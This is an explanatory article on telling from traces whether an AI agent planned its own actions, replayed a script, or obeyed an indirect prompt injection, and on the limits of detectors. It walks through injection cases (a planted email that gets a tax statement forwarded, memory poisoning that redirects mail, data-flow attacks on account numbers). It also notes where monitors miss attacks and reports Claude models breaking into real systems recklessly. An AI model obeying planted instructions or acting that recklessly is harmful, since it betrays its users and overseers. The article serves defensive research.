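# Telling whether an AI agent planned its own actions or followed an injected script

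## Where an agent's actions can come from, and who can see what

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result until it has finished its task. People and companies use agents to answer mail, write software, shop and post on forums. Most agents leave a record of their actions, and investigators usually start there after an accident or attack. But a recorded action may have come from the model working towards its task, from a program somebody wrote beforehand, or from an instruction an outsider planted in something the agent read, and the entry can look the same in all three cases.

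### The loop and its trace

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines an agent as a system in which the model decides for itself how to get what the user wants, rather than following a script. It lists four parts: the model; the harness, which is the software around the model, with the instructions and limits it imposes; the tools, such as email or a calendar; and the environment in which the agent runs.

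Suppose an assistant has access to its user's mailbox and files. The user asks it to summarise today's unread messages and draft a reply to each, a task that *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses to explain how attacks on agents work. The assistant writes the summary and the drafts, but it also forwards a document to a stranger.

The run starts when the harness places the user's request in the model's context, which is the text the model receives before each step. The model outputs a tool call, which is one use of outside software together with its arguments, such as list_messages with today's date. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The model then calls read_message for each email and create_draft for each reply. Between the fourth and fifth drafts, it also calls get_file with the name of a tax statement, and send_email with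 that file and an address the user has never written to. The loop stops when the model's output contains no tool call. The trace is the recorded sequence of calls, with their times and results if those were kept.

He and colleagues write the loop down in two lines:

H_t = (T, A_1 … A_t−1, O_1 … O_t−1)

A_t ~ π(· | H_t)

T is the user's task, the As are the agent's past actions and the Os are the results they returned. Together they make up the context H_t. The model, π, chooses its next action based on all of that context, including both the user's request and any emails from strangers. A trace lists the As and, if the operator (the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent) kept them, the Os. It doesn't record which part of H_t led to each action.

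### Three origins of one forwarded document

The assistant may have planned the step itself, even if the step was a bad mistake. Suppose the user's accountant mentions in an email that the tax statement never arrived. The assistant fetches the file, decides to send it instead of drafting a reply, and sends it to a wrong address from an old thread.

"Own planning" is a claim about what produced a tool call, and it doesn't require deciding whether the model is conscious. The claim is true when three conditions hold, each of which someone with enough access could check. First, a model produced the call at run time, so the harness's log contains a model output with that send_email in it. Second, the call serves a goal that the user or the operator openly gave, so an investigator can point to the message that gave it. Third, the call does not depend on a command from anyone without authority over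 the agent. If the emails contained the same facts but none of the commands, the agent would still make the call. Researchers check this third condition by re-running the agent.

A script could also have forwarded the document. Perhaps a programmer once wrote a rule into the product that sends every new tax document to a bookkeeping address, and the address has since passed to somebody else. That rule would run regardless of what the model outputs, so the document would still go out if a different model were used. The harness may well log the rule's send_email call in the same format as the model's.

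One of today's emails could instead come from an attacker and include a sentence below the greeting telling any AI assistant that reads it to send the newest tax statement to the attacker's chosen address. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker never touches the assistant's software. The agent calls read_message because the user's task requires it, the mail server returns the text, and the harness adds it to the context. The model then generates its next action from a context that includes the attacker's command. Language models cannot yet reliably separate instructions from data, so the model may act on that command.

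OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration on the company's own browser agent. The user asked for an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply. OpenAI lists attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages as other places where such text can appear.

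How visible the attack is depends on what the attacker wants. In the running example, the user asked only for drafts, so the theft needs tool calls that the task does not, which He and colleagues call a control-flow attack. In a data-flow attack, the agent uses the same tools it would have used anyway and only an argument changes, such as a bank account number in a draft. The list of tool names therefore looks normal.

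The planted sentence counts as an injected instruction because its author has no authority over the agent. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, puts OpenAI's own instructions first, then those of the developer who builds the product, then the user's. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher up delegates it. (OpenAI updated the document in August 2026; the changes it lists in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not mention these rules.)

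An ordinary email can make it hard to tell an injection from a model's mistake. Suppose the accountant had written "please send me the statement today", addressing the user, and the assistant had sent it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats injection as outside content that influences an agent more than the content's authority allows. The accountant's request fits that description, though nobody intended an attack. Most people would call it the model's mistake. The distinction depends on whether the writer meant to instruct the user or the assistant, which a trace doesn't record.

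The right repair depends on where the action came from. A stale rule needs one line of new code. An injection calls for tighter permissions, better separation of trusted from untrusted text, and a search for the attacker. If the model planned the action itself, the fault may lie in its training, and the same thing can happen in a mailbox that no attacker has written to. The origin also affects whether the product's maker, the attacker or the model's developer is to blame.

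Even a developer with complete transcripts can assign fault wrongly. In July 2026, Anthropic described three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. It judged them closer to operational failures, because someone had left a test environment open to the internet and the models' reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. In September, after a longer study of the same logged actions that included re-running the models from points in the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that the models were also at fault because they had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

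### Mixed cases

Many products are hard to assign to a single origin. Saved plans are probably the most common reason, because calling a model for every step of a routine job is slow and expensive.

*Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the LOOP Skill Engine, a system for jobs that recur every few minutes or hours. On the first run, a model plans the job, and the system records every tool call and replaces the parts that vary, such as the date or the text that an earlier step returned, with placeholders. From the second run on, a program replays the recorded calls without the model. In 100 replays of one plan, the tools, their order and the names of their arguments were identical every time. A three-step weather job took 7.82 seconds on average with the model and 0.90 seconds as a replay.

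A model chose the day-40 steps on day one, and a script now executes them. Before saving a plan, the engine checks only that the recording is not empty, contains no error words, avoids one file-editing tool and writes at least one file. It does not check whether each step served the user's task. Wang, Yu and colleagues concede that a poor but valid first run becomes permanent. By the same logic, if an injected instruction added a call on day one, that call could recur on every later run, long after the planted email was gone. An investigator who looked only at the later traces would find the script but no sign of the attacker.

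Other designs keep the model partly involved. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) applies the LOOP approach to websites: the model writes a workflow file once, and a separate engine executes it. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) describes a looser form of reuse, in which the system removes names and numbers from a successful run and keeps the outline as a template for later tasks. In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) combine saved code and model decisions within a single run. Each step of a web task may have saved code, and a check on the state of the page decides whether that code runs or the model works from a written description instead. Their system logs which happened at each step. They point out that without such a log, a maintainer cannot tell whether code ran or was only a suggestion in the instructions.

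An agent's character can also come from files its operator writes. On Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, operators set out their agents' beliefs, tone and posting rules in files with names like SOUL.md and HEARTBEAT.md. In *When Agents Talk*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) calls the result delegated agency. The agent MJ Rathbun, which published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer in February 2026, had such a file. The operator has authority over the agent, so the file is not an injection, and the model composes each post. If the operator openly takes responsibility for the file, the posts count as the agent's own planning towards the operator's goal. A reader of the site who sees a quarrelsome agent cannot tell whether its temper came from the model or from a line in the file.

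Users can legitimately tell agents to take orders from documents. A programmer who asks a coding agent for a new feature expects it to obey the project's README file, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* treats that as implied delegation. In a harder example from the same document, a user sends the assistant to a company wiki page for new security procedures, and an attacker has altered the page. OpenAI wants the model to stop and ask. The defence proposed by He and colleagues excludes the extreme case, in which the user says "complete the to-do list in this file" and an attacker can edit the file. The attacker needs no trickery there, because the user has already let the file decide what the agent does. The defence does cover partial delegation. If an agent is told to write to Alice if a web page is in English and to Bob otherwise, the user has let the page determine which of the two gets the message,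 but not add another recipient.

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested the case most likely to be mistaken for an agent's own planning. A seller controls only the text attached to its own product listing, and uses it to ask the shopping assistant to keep the product in focus, connect it to what the assistant knows about the user, and offer help with the next step. The text gives the assistant no new permissions and doesn't change the facts about the product. With GPT-5 as the assistant and six models playing the users, the simulated users accepted the seller's product more often than with neutral text, by an average of 77.4 percentage points in one test environment, 47.0 in the second and 33.7 in the third. No real customers took part, so the figures do not carry over to actual sales. Each recommendation could still be relevant to the task, true and within the rules. The only condition for own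 planning that fails is the one about outside commands.

### What each observer has

| Observer | Has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Tool calls with arguments, results and times; the harness's code; sometimes the reasoning trace | The full reasoning trace, if another company hosts the model; text which that company adds to the context |
| Model's developer, when it hosts the model | Text going into and out of the model, including hidden reasoning | The operator's code; steps that ran without the model |
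| User | The request, the replies, sometimes messages to and from tools | The operator's instructions |
| Website | Clicks, typing and their timing on its own pages; the text of those pages | The user's task; whatever the agent read elsewhere |
| Outsider | Public posts and their timestamps | Nearly everything else, including whether a person or an agent posted |

The reasoning trace is the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. OpenAI sometimes shows users and developers a summary of it but withholds the full text, partly because it may contain unsuitable content and partly for competitive reasons.

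The stranger who received the forwarded tax statement is an outsider, who has only an email from the user's address and the time it was sent. This evidence is equally consistent with all three origins and with a fourth, in which the user sent the email by hand. Moltbook's readers are in much the same position, since people can post through agent accounts using the site's programming interface, according to 10a Labs.

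If the assistant works through a browser, the webmail site can detect it opening a message, attaching a file and pressing send, and can measure the pauses between these actions. Timing may show whether a model was at work between the clicks. The gap between 7.82 and 0.90 seconds supports this, though it comes from one job on one machine. Timing seems a much weaker guide to whether the model was following its user or an attacker, because the model runs before each action in either case. A site does have the advantage of being able to search its own pages for planted text. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, suggests that host sites may also be able to detect what an agent has authority to do. That would help with a purchase beyond the agent's limit, but not with an injection that stays within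 it.

The operator can also check whether a model call came before the send_email call, search the code for a forwarding rule, and read the emails that the agent read. In a test case very like the running example, *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) traces an assistant's leak of a home address to the log entry for the email text that a tool returned at the third step, and then to specific phrases in that text. Nobody could trace the leak this way from a list of tool names, or from a log whose owner had deleted message contents for privacy.

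A full log also has limits. According to the *Model Spec*, developers using OpenAI's API can insert messages under the assistant's name, so that label does not prove that a model wrote the message. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, adds that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. An operator may therefore establish that the email caused the forwarding but still have to work out whether the user had authorised such an action. The survey also found that few of the systems it reviewed were reported to protect the trace from later changes, which matters a good deal when the operator who keeps the log is also under suspicion.

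## What a sequence of actions can reveal in principle

To work out where a trace T came from, an investigator can compare how probable T would be if the model had planned every step itself, if a script had produced the steps, or if the model had obeyed an injected instruction. Statisticians call these probabilities likelihoods and write them P(T | own planning), P(T | script) and P(T | injected instruction). Only the ratios between them count as evidence. If all three origins would produce a certain tool call equally often, the call doesn't help distinguish them, however alarming it looks.

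### Weighing three explanations

Bayes' rule turns the likelihoods into a verdict. The investigator multiplies each one by how common that origin was before anybody looked at the trace, then divides by the sum of the three products. Here is the calculation for the forwarded tax statement, with invented numbers:

| Origin | Share of sessions | Chance of this trace | Product | Probability given the trace |
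|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own planning | 98.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000099 | 32% |
| Script | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000010 | 3% |
| Injected instruction | 0.1% | 1 in 5 | 0.000200 | 65% |

The trace is 2,000 times as probable under an injection as under the model's own planning. But injections are so rare that there is still about a one in three chance that the model made the mistake on its own.

Nobody has exact figures like these for a real agent. A detector estimates them from past runs, and the estimate for the agent's own planning changes with the model and the task. The estimate for injections is even less reliable, because an attacker who knows which traces look suspicious can request actions that leave a different trace.

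The comparison also depends on what T contains. In *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of hijacked agent runs, the trace includes the model's reasoning, the tool calls and their results, and the user's organisation and contacts. Discarding part of a trace can make two origins harder to tell apart but never easier. For example, removing the tool-call arguments from the log removes the evidence of a data-flow attack.

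### The ceiling on any detector

Suppose an agent produces the same traces with the same frequencies whether it planned its actions or followed an injected script. A detector that reads only the trace must then flag both cases at the same rate, p. It wrongly flags a share p of innocent cases (its false-positive rate) and misses a share 1 − p of attacks. These two error rates always add up to 1, so the detector does no better than random guessing. More computing power or a better model would not change this.

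*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) proves the same thing about the agent's own decision to act. In one example, someone emails the agent to ask for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If the agent receives identical information whether the approval is real or forged, it pays with the same probability in both cases. The chance that it pays the fraudster and the chance that it refuses the honest colleague therefore sum to 1. The proof does not show that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment, and it no longer applies once somebody can check the claim, for example by asking the department head.

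In practice, two origins will usually produce overlapping but not identical distributions of traces. The standard measure of how far apart they are is the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the two origins' probabilities of producing a trace in any one set. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no trace in common. For a short list of possible traces, one can compute TV by adding up the absolute differences in each trace's probability and halving the total.

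When working for its user, an assistant might write drafts and do nothing else in 70% of runs, also look up a contact in 20%, and also send an email in 10%. Under a certain injection, the figures might be 50%, 20% and 30%. The differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so TV, which is half their sum, is 0.2. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the lowest achievable error as ½(1 − TV). If half of all runs contained the injection, even the best possible guesser would therefore be wrong in 40% of cases.

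Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this overlap into a limit on AUROC, a common score for detectors. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random positive case (here, an injected trace) than to a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their bound is:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

A detector flags some set of traces. Its detection rate is the probability of that set under injection, and its false-positive rate is the probability of the same set under normal work. By the definition of TV, these probabilities differ by at most TV, so the detection rate is at most the false-positive rate plus TV, and never more than 1. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate, so it is at most the area under the highest curve these limits allow, which is given by the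 formula above.

For TV = 0.2, the bound is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The true limit can be lower, as in the three-way example, where the best detector reaches only 0.62.

A detector with a high AUROC can also fall short of a practical target. Catching 90% of attacks while flagging 1% of innocent runs requires a TV of at least 0.89, where the bound on AUROC is already above 0.99. At a TV of 0.2, no detector that flags 1% of innocent runs can catch more than 21% of attacks.

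Sadasivan and colleagues wrote about human and machine prose, but their theorem holds for any two distributions, so it also covers traces. Their forecast doesn't transfer as easily. They argued that detection would get harder as models improved at imitating people, and they found that larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, did come closer to human text in a simplified vocabulary. But a better agent doesn't necessarily act more like a hijacked one. If it makes fewer odd calls in its ordinary work, the attacker's call might stand out more.

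Some evidence suggests that the overlap is considerable in practice. *AgentSentry* (2026) reports that two systems for monitoring traces worked best when an attack visibly changed the order of the tools. Most of their remaining failures came from planted text disguised as guidance on using a tool, which left the tool names, arguments and general order looking valid. Honest runs add to the problem because they also contain rare branches and optional calls.

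A poor score from one detector doesn't prove that all detectors would do poorly, though. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause, which in one version claimed that somebody had already authorised the assistant to act. Two Meta filters, trained to catch cruder attacks, scored between 0.43 and 0.59 AUROC at telling the versions apart. But the clauses do differ, so a reader who knew what to look for could do much better.

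### When more traces help

A detector can judge from several traces together, as Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a reply to Sadasivan and colleagues. Given n independent samples that all come from one source, the detector compares two distributions over collections of n samples. The TV between these distributions rises towards 1 as n grows, provided the single-sample TV is above zero. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving the single-sample TV quadruples the number needed.

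If a tool call appears in 60% of runs from one origin and 40% of runs from another, the total variation distance is again 0.2, and a guess from one run is right 60% of the time. A majority vote over 25 runs is right about 85% of the time, and over 101 runs about 98%.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news and encyclopedia text. With a simple classifier based on word counts, AUROC rose from 0.73 for one sample to 0.97 for two. This gain is surprisingly large, because if the classifier's scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a second independent sample would raise AUROC to only about 0.81. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from how they built the pairs and trained on them. There is no doubt that more samples help, and experiments on websites have also found that longer traces make agents easier to identify.

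However, this reply works only if all the samples share an origin. Chakraborty and colleagues had in mind a Twitter account where a bot would have written every post. A script that runs each morning is a similar case. But a planted email may affect only one session out of thousands, and pooling that session with the unaffected ones would hide the signal.

The samples must also be reasonably independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples, but the number needed then rises with the strength of the dependence and the size of the dependent groups. The LOOP engine's 100 identical replays are excellent evidence that a script was running, because a model that repeated its previous route 90% of the time would produce 100 identical runs in a row only about 3 times in 100,000. But they count as a single sample for determining whether the user's task or an injected instruction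 shaped the original plan, since all 100 are copies of one decision.

The best possible detector needs to know both distributions. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) criticises the theory of text detection for assuming one known distribution of human writing when students write in many different ways. The same objection seems to apply to agents, because "normal work" covers different models, harnesses and users. A detector that has learned one operator's traces may mistake another's for an attack.

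### Goals and rules

Nobody can list the probability of every trace a planner or a script might produce. Two groups of researchers have instead tried to define how a planner differs from a script.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent, in their sense, is a system best described by a goal and the actions that serve it. Their method calculates how probable the observed actions are under a weighted mixture of many rules, does the same for a mixture of goals, and gives the two mixtures equal odds at the start. The probability that the system is an agent is then

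P(agent | T) = P(T | goals) / [P(T | goals) + P(T | rules)]

One test used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device description was a rule that could use only the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it. The agent description was a goal of reaching one of the balloons, with some allowance for mistakes. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent description made its moves about 940 times as probable as the device description did. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the method favoured the device description by a factor of hundreds of millions, and it also clearly favoured that description when the triangle followed walls. For 100 random moves, the method assigned a probability of 92% to the device description and 8% to the agent description, though neither predicted the moves well.

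In one case relevant to hijacked agents, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to another. The method classified the triangle as an agent with near certainty when goals could change along the way, but favored the rule description when each run had to have a single goal. An assistant that writes four drafts for its user and then sends a tax statement to a stranger changes course in a similar way. An investigator would have to compare "one goal throughout" with "a new goal after the fourth email". Classifying the assistant as an agent or a device can't settle which is right, because a model that obeys an attacker is still pursuing a goal.

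Whether a sequence of actions appears goal-directed depends heavily on which goals are considered. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that for any policy without randomness, there is a goal that only that policy pursues perfectly. They construct the goal so that success remains possible only while the system does exactly what the policy would do. By this standard, every fixed script is an ideal agent. The three, including McGregor, who also co-wrote *Agents and Devices*, doubt that behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues similarly that measurements of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits a system.

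That is a serious objection to a general test for agency, but it is weaker here because the user has openly given the assistant a task. An investigator can compare the trace with that task instead of searching through every possible goal. The 2018 paper also suggests giving complicated goals less weight from the start, which would penalise the goal "do exactly what this script does".

Another fault of the 2018 method, according to *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), is that it considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. The paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

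Their example is a mouse on ice, choosing between a square on its left and one on its right. It reaches the square it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, going left becomes the better choice. A mouse that wants cheese will start going left if it can learn of the change, for example over repeated trials, but a clockwork mouse that always turns right will keep doing so.

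Under this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if its heater began cooling the room, although the thermostat and its designers together are one. Kenton and colleagues also exclude most trained game-playing programs, because the programs' policies stop changing after training. A language model's weights are usually fixed too, but the model can read about a change in its context and act on it in the same run, which is arguably the kind of adaptation the definition requires. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the result can depend on how the researcher draws the causal diagram, and proposes a graded measure instead of a yes-or-no answer.

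### A route replayed after the page changes

Suppose an agent downloads the newest invoice from a supplier's website every morning. The site's menu lists Home, Orders and Invoices. The trace shows a click on the third link, then a click on Download, the first button on the next page. A script that stores those two positions produces this trace every day. If a model that reads the menu produces it on 95% of days, the likelihood ratio of script to model is 1 to 0.95, so one ordinary morning provides almost no evidence about which produced the trace.

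The supplier adds a link called Offers after Home, so the third link is now Orders, and the first button on the Orders page is Cancel order. The script still clicks the third link and then the first button, which cancels an order. A model that reads the new menu would normally click the fourth link and download the invoice. If the model would make the script's mistake one time in 100, those clicks are 100 times as probable under the script as under the model. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a script rises to 99%.

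In Orseau and colleagues' terms, the trace still fits the rule "third link, first button" but no longer fits the goal "get the invoice". In Kenton and colleagues' terms, the redesign changed what a click on the third link does, and the behaviour did not adapt. The inference holds only if the model could see the new menu. If the harness had sent it a screenshot from before the redesign, a planning model would have made the same error.

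A click on the fourth link would prove less, because it rules out a script that stores positions but not one that searches the page for the word "Invoices". Renaming the link to "Billing documents" would probably stop that script too, though a more elaborate one might still find the link. In a system such as SKILL.nb, which can hand a step to a model when its saved code no longer fits the page, the click may come from saved code on one run and from a model on the next.

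Adaptation also doesn't show whose goal the agent was serving. A model obeying a planted command to send the invoice to a stranger would find the moved link just as easily. To learn whether the command changed the agent's actions, a researcher has to remove the command without changing the link.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a detector that is good at telling injected actions from planned ones can produce mostly false alarms if the base rate, the share of examined sessions that contain an attack, is low. Suppose an operator screens 10,000 sessions, and the agent obeyed an injection in 10 of them. A detector that catches 95% of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990 will raise about 9.5 true alarms and 100 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in eleven is real.

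Such a detector already needs a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.94, by the inequality behind the AUROC bound. Its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,000 for half of its alarms to be real, and to roughly 1 in 9,500 for nine in ten to be real.

*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of detectors that scan text for injections, shows how much less reliable alarms become when injections are rare. With 90 harmless texts for every 10 injected ones, 89.3% of alarms from the best-known model, a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, would be correct. With 999 harmless texts for every injected one, the same detector's figure would fall to 7.0%. The figure for DistilBERT, a smaller model, would fall from 81.3% to 3.8%. False alarms are more common on harmless texts chosen for their difficulty. The DeBERTa detector wrongly flagged at least 15.5% of these at any setting that caught at least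 half of the attacks.

Security engineers have known about this problem since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson described it for network intrusion detection. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still has no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate needs to be.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms if its errors are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would keep about 9 of the 9.5 true alarms and only 1 of the 100 false ones. If both checks react to the same feature, such as an unfamiliar recipient, the second will repeat most of the first one's false alarms.

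The calculation also changes when an investigator already knows that something went wrong, such as a tax statement reaching a stranger, because the session is no longer a random one. If one such leak in five came from an injection, an alarm from the same detector would raise the probability of an injection to 96%. That figure assumes that the detector still flags only 1% of innocent sessions, which is doubtful here. The innocent sessions that look most like attacks are those in which an agent sent a private document to the wrong person by mistake, so the operator would have to measure the false-positive rate on them separately.

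## Classifiers that read logged tool calls

An operator who has kept an agent's tool-call logs can run a classifier over them without modifying the agent. Researchers train these classifiers on runs whose origin they know, usually because they staged the attacks themselves, then test them on runs the classifiers have not seen. Published detection rates are often above 95%, but some fall sharply, or come with many more false alarms, when the test includes new tasks or innocent runs that resemble the attack.

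### A memory lookup before an email

The simplest signature proposed so far is a pair of calls in a fixed order. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studies agents that keep notes between sessions. The attacker plants a document containing a false company rule, such as a requirement to send outgoing mail to an outside auditor, and the agent saves the rule to its memory. In a later session, the user asks the agent to send an ordinary email. The agent looks up the rule, then sends the email to the attacker.

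Leong analysed 2,520 runs of this attack on nine downloadable models, with no defence and with six different ones. The agent emailed the outsider in 1,919 runs. A one-line rule flags any run in which the agent called recall_fact before send_email. It caught 97.9% of the successful attacks and flagged 40 of the other 601 runs (6.7%), for an AUROC of 0.956. The rule uses only the names and order of the calls, so it would work on a log with every message and address deleted.

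There is a good reason for the order. The attacker's address was in the agent's memory, and the tool that lists memory entries showed their titles without their contents, so the agent normally had to call recall_fact to learn where to send the email. In later experiments that kept the address behind a logged memory call, a lookup came first in all 289 successful attacks, across 87 scenarios. (The individual experiments were small. If repeats of a scenario count as one observation, none of them can rule out exceptions in 10% of cases.)

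The false-positive rate of 6.7% is much less informative, because all 601 comparison sessions also contained the attack and none was ordinary work. In 320 of them, the defence removed the recall tool, so the agent could not have produced the signature.

A more elaborate classifier did not add much. Leong trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on 19 features such as the number of lookups and the first tool called. Its AUROC was 0.990. But the 2,520 sessions contained only 22 distinct combinations of those features, and 2,517 of the sessions had the same combination as a session in the training data. A lookup table that stored the most common label for each combination also scored 0.990.

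Leong then tested the classifier on 4,160 sessions without attacks, run across 13 models. The agent's memory held up to five harmless facts, such as meeting times, and its task was to email the team. The classifier flagged 24.7% of sessions when looking things up was optional and 57.6% when the instructions required it. It flagged exactly those sessions in which the agent looked something up before emailing.

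How often the classifier flagged innocent sessions depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models usually checked their memory before writing, and the classifier flagged between 76% and 100% of their innocent sessions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote without checking, so it flagged none of theirs. But when GPT-4.1 had a search tool instead of one that needed an exact title, it searched before sending in 82.5% of innocent sessions. An operator who changed the memory tool would therefore have to measure the false-positive rate again.

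An earlier version of the study recommended the signature as a first filter, followed by a check on the recipient. Leong has withdrawn that advice. If one session in 100 contained an attack, even the lower false-positive rate would produce about 25 false alarms for each real one. Adding the recipient check, so that an alarm required both a memory lookup and an outside recipient, still produced 58 false alarms (45%) in 129 sessions where an agent correctly emailed a client, supplier or auditor.

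The order of calls doesn't show that the agent obeyed the planted rule, either. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini looked up the rule in all 20 of their sessions and still wrote only to the legitimate recipient. The trained classifier had also learned to depend on a particular tool's name. It caught none of the 37 successful attacks in which agents leaked a document through share_document instead of send_email, but caught all 37 after Leong relabelled the sharing calls as emails.

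The approach also requires the agent to read its memory through a visible tool call. In many products the harness automatically inserts saved notes into the context, which leaves no record in the log. When Leong delivered the planted rule in the context instead of storing it in memory, 14 of the 21 successful attacks on GPT-4.1 and 28 of the 30 on Gemini 2.5 Pro had no lookup before the email. In a further test, the rule was saved and read outside the log, and none of the 53 successful attacks showed either memory signature (a lookup before sending or a save before sending).

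A missing lookup is fairly good evidence that the instruction did not come through a logged memory tool, but finding one is very weak evidence of whether there was an instruction at all.

### Where each argument came from

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) records where each argument of each tool call came from, which Leong's classifier leaves out. An argument can come from the user's request, a trusted source such as the user's contacts, or text that an outsider could have written. The system links arguments to their sources in a provenance graph. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in bills.txt, the graph connects the account number in the payment call to the call that read the file.

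A classifier built from decision trees then scores every call that changes something, such as a payment or a deletion. Its 17 features include which tools the agent called earlier and how many of the call's arguments came from text written by outsiders. One feature checks whether a value that supposedly came from the user appears word for word in outside text, such as a stranger's email. The system allows calls that score below 0.33 and blocks those that score 0.66 or above.

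For the calls in between, the system looks up sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, in a list drawn from earlier benign runs. It allows the call if the values are on the list and come from a trusted source. Otherwise, a language model decides whether to allow the call by comparing it with the user's request and an excerpt of the outside text.

Existing collections had far too few examples for Sequeira and Iqbal, so they had a language model invent 757 tasks for seven agents, which handled jobs such as banking, travel and shopping, and write 3,734 rewordings of them. Adding attacks from two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, gave them 5,380 traces, including 2,081 successful attacks. When they replayed these logs through the system, it blocked 96.8% of attacks and stopped 3.6% of benign runs. The decision trees made 96.1% of the decisions without help.

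The comparison with the user's request works well even without the graph. With carefully tuned instructions, the language model alone blocked 95.4% of attacks and stopped 2.0% of innocent runs, but with a plainer prompt it blocked 75.5% and stopped 18.0%. The graph seems to save time and reduce the dependence on a well-written prompt more than it improves the best achievable accuracy.

In a much harder test, Sequeira and Iqbal trained the system on tasks they had invented and ran it on the benchmarks' own tasks, which it had not seen. It still blocked 90.9% of attacks, but it also stopped 35.6% of innocent runs, including more than half of the shopping agent's. The user requests were new to the system, but it had already seen the attackers' goals in training because the invented tasks borrowed their attacks from the same benchmarks. It might have missed more attacks if those goals had also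 been new.

A fairly clear cause of the failure is the difference between the training data and the benchmark. A typical benchmark request is to read a file and pay the bill in it, so the recipient and the amount come from the file. In the training data, users had mostly supplied at least one such detail themselves, so an account number from a file was a sign of an attack. Unfamiliar sequences of tools added to the problem. A version that used simple hand-written tests instead of decision trees did better, blocking 95.0% of attacks and stopping 20.9% of innocent runs.

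This system also needs more than an ordinary log, because it relies on the agent to report the source of each argument in extra fields that the harness adds to every tool. The feature that searches for copied text can expose some false reports, but Sequeira and Iqbal concede that an attacker might influence the others. An investigator whose logs lack these fields would have to reconstruct the sources by matching text, which becomes difficult once the agent has paraphrased or calculated a value.

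### When only an argument changes

Control-flow attacks add a step to the task, while data-flow attacks change only what goes into an expected one. Suppose somebody has altered bills.txt before the agent reads it:

| Step | Original file | Altered file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_file: bills.txt | read_file: bills.txt |
| 2 | send_money: electricity company's account, 80 euros | send_money: attacker's account, 80 euros |

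The user's request requires both calls, and the payment can't come first because the agent doesn't yet know the amount. The attacker has no reason to change the calls or their order. A classifier that receives only tool names and their order gets the same input whether or not the agent followed an injected script, so it has to give the same answer.

Leong's memory attack is largely of this kind. The user wanted an email and the agent sent one, but the planted rule changed the recipient. An agent that hasn't been attacked makes the same calls in the same order when it looks up a deadline and then emails its team, which is why the false-positive rate was so high.

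The source of the account number can separate the two cases only if the user supplied the number. The agent then takes it from the request in a legitimate payment and from the file in a diverted one. If the user said only "pay the bill", the number comes from the file either way, so the provenance graphs also match.

At that point the file itself has to be read, and Sequeira and Iqbal's system uses a language model to do this. If the attacker has added "use this account instead" to the end of an invoice, the model can notice a command where there are normally only facts. Sequeira and Iqbal concede that it will not reliably catch a fake invoice that looks real and has the attacker's account number in the usual place. Checking earlier payments to the same company or phoning it might help.

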